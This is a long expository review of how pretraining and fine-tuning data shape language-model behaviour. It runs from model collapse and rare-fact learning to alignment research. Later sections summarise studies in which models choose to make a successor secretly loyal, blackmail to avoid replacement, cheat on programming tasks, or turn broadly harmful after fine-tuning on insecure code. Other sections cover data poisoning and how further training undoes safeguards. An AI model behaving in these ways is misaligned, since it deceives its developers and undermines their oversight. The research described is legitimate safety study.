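*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result for a bell curve. If each generation fits a new curve to samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With the maximum-likelihood estimate and n samples, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is about 37% of the original.

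In these experiments, synthetic data replaced the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models have written. For linear regression, this follows from how the errors add up. When data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. When data accumulate, the second generation adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

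Later work disputes how conclusive this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another in which accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training on the real data alone.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* asks whether the error grows without limit, while some of its critics ask whether synthetic data make the model worse at all. Both sides can be right, because a bounded error can still be larger than the error from real data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse is inevitable without any real data, and reports a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keep the process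 stable.

The collapse experiments differ from what Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, for instance, each generation trained on unfiltered samples from the previous model. The Olmo 3 developers gave a rewriting model real documents to work from, filtered out faulty reasoning traces, and kept about 42% of the mixture free of synthetic sources. The experiments may apply more directly to web pages that developers collect without knowing who or what wrote them. Li and colleagues' crawl ends before 2023, but Dolma 3's continues to the end of 2024, when chatbots had been in wide public use for two years.

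## What next-token prediction learns from how often and in what form things appear

A language model's loss is lowest when it gives each token the probability that token has in the training corpus after the same context. Because of this conditional imitation, a model trained on recipes, news reports and Python code learns separate patterns for the kinds of text it can tell apart, rather than learning to write an average of the three.

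### How a prompt selects a pattern

Let k stand for a kind of text, such as a recipe or a news report. The ideal prediction is a weighted average over the kinds:

P(next token | context) = Σ P(k | context) × P(next token | context, k)

The weight a model gives each source depends on the context. Suppose that 1% of the documents in a corpus are poems and the rest are news reports, and that a certain phrase opens one poem in 100 and one news report in 100,000. After that phrase, the odds are 0.01 × 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 10 to 1 in favour of a poem, so the ideal model continues as a poem about 91% of the time. After a phrase that is equally common in both, it does so 1% of the time. A source's mixture weight has the most influence when the context doesn't make clear which source the text comes from.

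The form of a prompt also affects a pretrained model's reply. A question laid out like an exam paper makes an exam answer likely, and the same question written like a careless forum post makes a careless reply likely, because such replies followed such posts in the corpus. If most pages containing a question follow it with a popular wrong answer, the model lowers its loss by predicting that answer.

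Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, describe an earlier proposal that pretraining gives a model a set of tasks with a probability for each, and that the examples in a prompt indicate which task to continue with. Taken strictly, this would limit a model to tasks in its corpus. In their own experiments, described below, some models also performed tasks that were not in the corpus.

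### Facts that appear in few documents

A fact may appear only a few times in a real model's very long training run. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took several thousand trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

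The counts are rough. Of 300 matching documents the researchers read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons other than rarity. Human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so their results are weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

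A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained a second one after deleting every document that matched any of a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

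Collecting more web text helps less than one might expect, because different corpora mostly lack the same facts. Across five pretraining datasets, the rank correlations between the number of documents about each fact ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models know more rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend for BLOOM that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the 2022 models it is based on, so only the direction is informative. A more recent survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), concludes that scaling has improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persist. Retrieval, which puts a relevant document into the prompt, reduces the model's need to memorise the fact.

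### Thresholds in mixture weight and model size

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises gradually with the number of documents. Under controlled conditions, it can also rise suddenly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into FineWeb-Edu. They varied the share of biographies, trained models on 32 billion tokens, and asked the models for the facts.

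A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them as their share of the mixture rose from 10% to 25%. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and 80% at a 40% share. Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero until the model was large enough, then rose quickly to over 60%.

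Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model sixteen times as long at a share of 20%, its accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

They explain this with a capacity argument. A network can store a limited amount of information, so the lowest loss comes from storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit. Let r be the share of biographies and p the probability that a given fact comes up in a draw from them. Storing one bit about that fact lowers the average loss by r × p. Using the same bit for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × v, where v is the value of one more bit of knowledge about the web. Facts are worth storing only if

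r × p > (1 − r) × v

Suppose that p is one in a million and v is 0.3 in a million. At a share of 20%, a bit used for a biography is worth 0.20 millionths and a bit used for web text is worth 0.24, so the best model stores no biographies. At 25%, the values are 0.25 and 0.225, so storing biographies is better. Every invented fact has the same frequency, so they all become worth storing at the same share. The comparison doesn't depend on the length of training, which is consistent with longer training failing to help. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so v is lower and the threshold falls.

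If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size M with exponent α, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies appear more often than others in the training data. They predicted that α + 1 would be 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

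The argument also explains why deleting some of the biographies can help a model learn more of them. Deleting half, while keeping their total share of the mixture the same, doubles the frequency of those that remain. For the 410-million-parameter model, this raised accuracy over the whole collection from near zero to 37%. Keeping 62.5% of the biographies left each one too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero. Restating facts compactly also helps, because each fact then takes fewer tokens and can appear more often. When Gu and colleagues added short summary lines to real Wikipedia biographies, a model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

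Facts in natural text vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so each may cross its threshold at a different point. This could produce the gradual curve that Kandpal and colleagues measured even if each fact is learned abruptly. The thresholds also complicate the searches for mixture weights described in the previous section, because a proxy model with 30 million parameters may gain nothing from a source from which a large model would learn a lot.

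Two results from 2025 leave open whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to teach one kind of rare association to models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the documents' share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. *Hubble* (2025), which inserted texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, reports an opposing effect called dilution, in which the same text has less effect on the model when the training set is larger. A single association takes up very little capacity, so a model may still learn it at frequencies too low for learning a large collection of separate facts.

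### Facts stated in one direction

A model may be able to recall even a frequent fact only in the form in which the corpus states it. The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could already know the answers (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Some statements put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. When a prompt gave the second half of a statement and asked for the first, the right answer was no more likely than random words.

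The loss on such a statement has two parts, for a name A and a description B:

−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Training lowers the second part by making the description likely after the name. The loss doesn't require the name to be likely after the description, because the description never comes first in the training text. A reader would apply the rule that if A is the director of a film, the director of the film is A, but a model has the same training loss with or without that rule.

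Swapping the two halves of a statement isn't always valid, since "A cat is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a cat. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the reversal curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by". A test that only swaps the words may penalise a model for a correct answer.

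Larger corpora don't remove the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute its persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens may state many facts in only one direction. They trained models on both ordinary text and reversed copies that kept names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

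Changing the training objective can also help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill in missing passages, answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions correctly, while Llama, a next-token predictor, got none right. Fine-tuning Llama with a similar objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

These repairs may not teach the general rule. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared objectives of this kind on four sets of reversal questions. Models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict the missing name. Measurements inside the networks were consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one per direction, and gave little evidence of a single shared entry. If so, the repaired models have only learned more examples, and a fact that appears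 in just one direction during training would still be hard to reverse.

### Common and rare versions of a task

A person who can decode a message by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet can also do it with a shift of two. For a language model, these are different tasks in one respect: the 13-place cipher, which people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, is about 60 times as common in web text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models would do better on tasks and answers that are common in text, even where a fixed procedure gives the right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4's results include these:

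| Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Decode the 13-place cipher, by how probable the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by how probable the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encode with the 13-place cipher, by how probable the input is | 21% | 11% |

The probable sentences came from a news site. To make improbable ones, McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length and then shuffled the word order.

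Bayes' rule suggests why the answer's probability matters. The most likely output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) makes a difference only when a model decodes imperfectly, because more than one output is then a candidate. Suppose the right sentence fits the coded message ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in text. The model will then favor the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, in which each letter had been shifted 12 places, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

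McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts that didn't ask for intermediate steps, so the scores don't show the best that GPT-4 could do. They claim only that rare cases are harder than common ones of the same complexity.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did almost as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the 13-place cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

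The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder versions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In another test, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more reasoning tokens on the second task. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these accuracy figures are out of date. The acronym result suggests that even a model that gets both versions right may need more computation for the rare one.

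### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Developers first found this ability, called in-context learning, in models trained only to predict text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated whether it arises from how words recur in the training data. They call data bursty when, for example, a rare surname is absent from thousands of documents and then appears ten times in one.

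The experiment used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each training sequence contained eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the ninth drawing's character had already appeared three times, so the network could either predict its label from earlier training or copy it from the sequence. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random and copying rarely helped.

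Chan and colleagues then tested in-context learning and memory separately. They tested in-context learning with new characters whose labels were randomly assigned, so the model could get the labels only from examples in the sequence. They tested memory with familiar characters whose labels were not in the sequence. A higher share of bursty training sequences improved in-context learning and worsened memory. With that share at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did giving each character several possible labels that stayed fixed only within a sequence. Each of these changes makes labels harder to memorise or copying more useful.

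When all characters were equally common, no network was good at both memorising characters and learning them from context. A network could do both when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent near 1, in which the tenth most common character appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Natural languages have roughly this distribution. The network memorised the common characters but not the rare ones, which it learned from context. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn from context even with the same size and training data.

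### From a list of tasks to a general method

These experiments don't show how different a new task can be from the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues studied this with problems for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, w. A sequence gave up to 16 examples of an input x and an output

y = w · x + noise

and the network had to predict the next output. The researchers drew M tasks at random before training and used only those.

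A network can solve such problems by remembering all M tasks and checking which of them fit the examples. The best predictor of this kind takes a weighted average of the known tasks, where the weight of each is proportional to

exp(−sum of squared errors / 2σ²)

The noise variance σ² was 0.25, so a task that missed one output by 1 had its weight multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.14. This method is optimal on the training tasks but poor on a task that isn't on the list. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates w from the examples alone:

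w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is optimal when the task can be any list of eight numbers drawn from a bell curve.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had memorised the list of tasks, and it failed on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, this extra training moved the network closer to the memorised list, while above it the network moved closer to ridge regression, even though the number of tasks was still finite.

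The training loss alone can't explain this, because the memorised list always has the lower loss on the training tasks. The network's inductive bias must favour the general method once the list becomes long. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider ones raised it, presumably by making a long list easier to store. The experiment used small networks and one family of problems, so the number 16,384 doesn't apply directly to text. The experiment does show that a prompt can do more than select a task from the corpus, and that the variety of training tasks can matter more than the number of examples of each.

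### Distance from the training data

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested variety on a task closer to programming. They listed about 7 million arithmetic programs, such as x + sin(x), with up to six operations each. A transformer received 1,000 inputs and outputs of a program and had to write a program with the same behaviour. The researchers could measure how far each test program was from the nearest training program, both in structure and in the shape of its curve.

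They compared three ways of choosing a million training programs. One spread them evenly over program structures, one over kinds of behaviour, and one sampled widely from both. The scores are pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Training programs varied in | Test: both varied | Test: behaviour varied | Test: structure varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
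| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained on data that varied only in behaviour scored best on a test that matched its training data and worst on the other tests, so a developer who ran only the matching test would have chosen that training set.

When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training programs, the ones the models solved were closer to the training programs, on average, than the ones they failed. When the training set varied in both respects, nearly every test program was close to a training program, and the difference almost disappeared. This is a correlation, and programs with few training programs nearby may also be harder for other reasons.

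In another experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on programs near the centre of their map and tested them on programs outside that region. Pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside the region when the unfamiliar programs differed in behaviour, but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when they differed in structure. The models could apparently combine known structures to produce new curves, but had more trouble writing new structures. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large commercial models often score well on benchmarks because the tasks are similarly close to their training data. The experiment can't establish this, because the models tested had at most eight layers and wrote no intermediate reasoning.

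### Why a lower average loss can leave some answers out of reach

If a program can check the answers, a model doesn't have to be right on its first attempt. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the best one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the average loss is a poor guide to how well this works. For prompts x and responses y from the data distribution π, they compare π(y | x) with the model's probability π̂(y | x):

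Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

This is the share of cases in which the model gives the response a probability at least N times lower than the data distribution does, so lower values mean better coverage. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data distribution's probability to the model's. It can fall because many small errors shrink, even while a few large ones grow.

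Suppose that each prompt has one right response. An early version of a model gives it a probability of 10% on every prompt. A later version gives it 90% on nine prompts in ten and 0.01% on the rest:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Solved in one attempt | 10% | 81% |
| Solved in 100 attempts | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 10% |

The later version has a much lower average loss and does much better on single attempts. But on a tenth of the prompts, it has almost no chance of producing the right response, even in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they trained models to reason about graphs. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N (the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts) better than KL divergence did.

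The loss does limit Cov_N, which is never more than the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e). But the divergence for a whole response adds up over its tokens. If it totals 10, the bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% only with roughly e^100 attempts. In the graph experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length.

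The one-in-a-thousand phrase from the discussion of model collapse shows how this is possible. If the dataset misses the phrase and the model gives it a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, but coverage fails only in the one case in a thousand where the phrase is the response. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that next-token training can reach good coverage sooner than a low KL divergence. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly. The result is useful for a particular task only if good responses to that task are also reasonably likely in the corpus.

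Coverage also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes writes. A developer who picks the saved version with the lowest loss may therefore start reinforcement learning from a worse model. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares saved versions with one another. In the graph task, it selected versions with a higher pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

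## How a small share of text changes behaviour on other subjects

A language model uses cues in a text to predict what comes next, so training text on one subject can change its behaviour on another if the two share cues. For example, a chatbot's instructions indicate that the next words come from an AI assistant, and the web is full of novels, news stories and research papers about how AI systems behave. If those pages mostly describe machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, the model becomes more likely to continue "You are an AI" with deceptive text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the people who build or use the system.

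### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text, changing only the text about AI. One model got the ordinary mixture. For a second, they used a keyword filter to remove most pages about AI, about 9% of all documents, and repeated other pages to fill the gap. Two more models got the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed an AI misbehaving, and the other's showed an AI considering misbehaving and deciding against it.

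The test had 4,174 questions, which another language model wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each type per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

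The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives this share for the first group of questions after the models had identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
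| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| About 1% misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| About 1% well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples changed the answers far more than removing bad ones did, and it also changed answers to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others.

The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%. The model trained on unchanged text favoured one position more than the other models did, so its 45% may partly reflect the order of the options rather than their content. The drop to 9% shows that the added documents taught a model which answer to give, but 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a preference for misbehaviour. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so they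 couldn't measure how much the scores vary between random seeds.

Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. Afterwards, the model trained with added stories of misbehaviour had a lower rate of misbehaviour (21%) than the model trained on unchanged text (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to target in post-training.

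The timing of the documents changed this result. In another version, the researchers trained the finished ordinary model on a billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action on 73% of matching questions if the documents described misbehaviour, and on 1% if they described good behaviour. After post-training, without the instruction to be harmless, the figures were 46% and 15%, compared with 35% for the unchanged model. Stories of misbehaviour still increased misaligned choices after post-training when they were added to the finished model, but not when they were spread through the whole of training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

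Their other tests suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. They tried mid-training on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents, despite totalling about 880 million tokens. This may be because much of a novel is plot and scenery, but the targeted documents also resembled the test questions much more closely. On a standard personality questionnaire, adding the targeted documents barely changed traits such as openness and extraversion. It lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

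The documents may also have reduced general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 2 to 4 points lower in models trained with the added good examples, and the largest losses were on questions about everyday physics and school science. Each condition was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Alignment midtraining means adding documents about desired behaviour between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training,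 which ended with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

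The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that tended to draw out deceptive replies. In another, a model about to be replaced could blackmail someone. The models trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly on five of the seven. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. This suggests that the subject of the documents may have mattered more than how the AI in them behaved.

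In the last group of tests, the three models worked as agents. Some tasks were programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and others gave them a chance to break rules in secret. Their average scores did not differ significantly.

Several differences between the two experiments could account for their results:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
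| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | None |
| Post-training | Example answers and preference pairs, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Reasoning before an answer | No | Yes |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

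The results conflict less than they appear to, because both teams found an effect on the same questions. Tice and colleagues didn't run agent tests because their models were too weak. The distance between the documents and the tests could therefore explain most of the disagreement by itself, and the weak results from the novels support this explanation.

The amount of synthetic text is a less convincing explanation. The smaller model's largest effects before post-training came from 500 million tokens, not much more than the 340 million OpenAI used. But a larger model with much more pretraining might need more documents, and OpenAI's researchers say 340 million tokens may have been too few.

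Reinforcement learning probably contributed. All the models' scores improved during this stage on every chat test except blackmail, which could have hidden any difference the documents had made. The models still differed on the two-option questions afterwards, so this stage didn't erase every difference. Finally, the larger model already behaved well on those questions without any documents, which left less room for improvement. Separating these factors would require a trial that changed one at a time.

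### Fine-tuning examples that contradict earlier text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could control how later training examples related to earlier documents. A model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a charter with seven rules or by taking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents in which dispatchers follow the charter, and another on documents in which dispatchers maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples of the task.

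In the first version, every example was ambiguous, because the charter and the profit motive led to the same ship. When two rules fit every example equally well, the training distribution can't determine which one the model learns. Here, the earlier documents determined it. On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

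The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the earlier documents. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%.

As with the pet door's rare night pictures, the examples that the model gets wrong have the most influence on each update. Suppose the charter model gives the right ship a probability of 0.99 in ambiguous cases and 0.1 in contradictory ones. If each example counts by its gap from 1, the two groups contribute

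8,028 × 0.01 = 80 and 164 × 0.9 = 148

The contradictory 2% of the data contributes nearly twice as much as the rest. The ambiguous examples don't counteract this effect, because a profit-seeking model also gets them right.

The contradictory examples changed the model's choices but not what it wrote about the charter. In ordinary chat, both versions of the charter model could state the rules and endorsed them about equally often. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its principles would have missed the difference in its choices.

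Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach a model rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on choices that illustrated five of the seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had first been trained on documents about the charter, and 19% of the time if it hadn't. For Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents included examples of dispatchers following those two rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions.

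The post-training method also mattered. With ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following in one model by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the most profitable ship. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's models retained what the documents had taught but didn't use it in agent tasks. However, the ship problem is artificial and its rules were all invented, so the percentages may not apply to behaviour that a model has seen in many other contexts.

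### Removing a subject from the corpus

Filtering training data can be more effective at removing knowledge than at changing a habit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with and without text about dangerous biology. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. A more careful version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which returned about half of them to the corpus. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

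O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological threats. Choosing the longest of the four options was right 46% of the time, so they made two versions with answers that were harder to guess. For the first, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on tests unrelated to biology showed no apparent loss.

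Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data is also hard to add later. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, though that is still only about 0.05% of the tokens in the original run. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text may be the harder part for an attacker. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid another method, which disrupts a finished model's processing of the subject.

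Filtered models can still use information in their prompts, and they did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The rival method prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of them held up when a model was both trained further and given a passage. The researchers also tried adding documents with false biological claims during mid-training, but these often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

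Removing whole documents also discards useful text, such as an article about growing vegetables in water that contains one sentence on food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one method, the model can read a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In another, a blank marker also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

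The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with blanked-out medical tokens was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

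Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical training it takes to undo the filtering. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering, as it did after a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Larger models need fewer of these tokens relative to their pretraining, so the absolute advantage of filtering over unlearning grows, but neither method's effect is permanent. Filtering became much less effective when the classifier mislabelled even slightly more tokens. This is consistent with models learning from short fragments, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

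These results seem to contradict the experiments on AI stories, where removing text did less than adding it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one set concerns knowledge and the other concerns propensities. A precise fact about a virus comes from a small set of documents, and without them the model cannot work it out. Rudeness or dishonesty requires no special facts, and a model can learn it from almost any record of people behaving badly. Earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. The distinction fits the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering for knowledge and propensities in the same way.

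### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

The fine-tuning examples in the ship experiment changed behaviour on the task they illustrated. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside its subject, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions unrelated to code. The effect, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

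Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so training on code as such isn't the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't produce it either when the prompts gave an educational purpose for the code. Both the original and educational versions contained the flawed code, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed.

One explanation uses the idea that a model weighs up which kind of writer is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a proposal by Marks and colleagues, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns many characters during pretraining and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Suppose the model initially gives 99% weight to a careful helper and 1% to a saboteur. The helper writes a hidden flaw in one answer in 1,000, and the saboteur in one answer in ten.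 After a single flawed answer, the odds are

0.99 × 0.001 to 0.01 × 0.1

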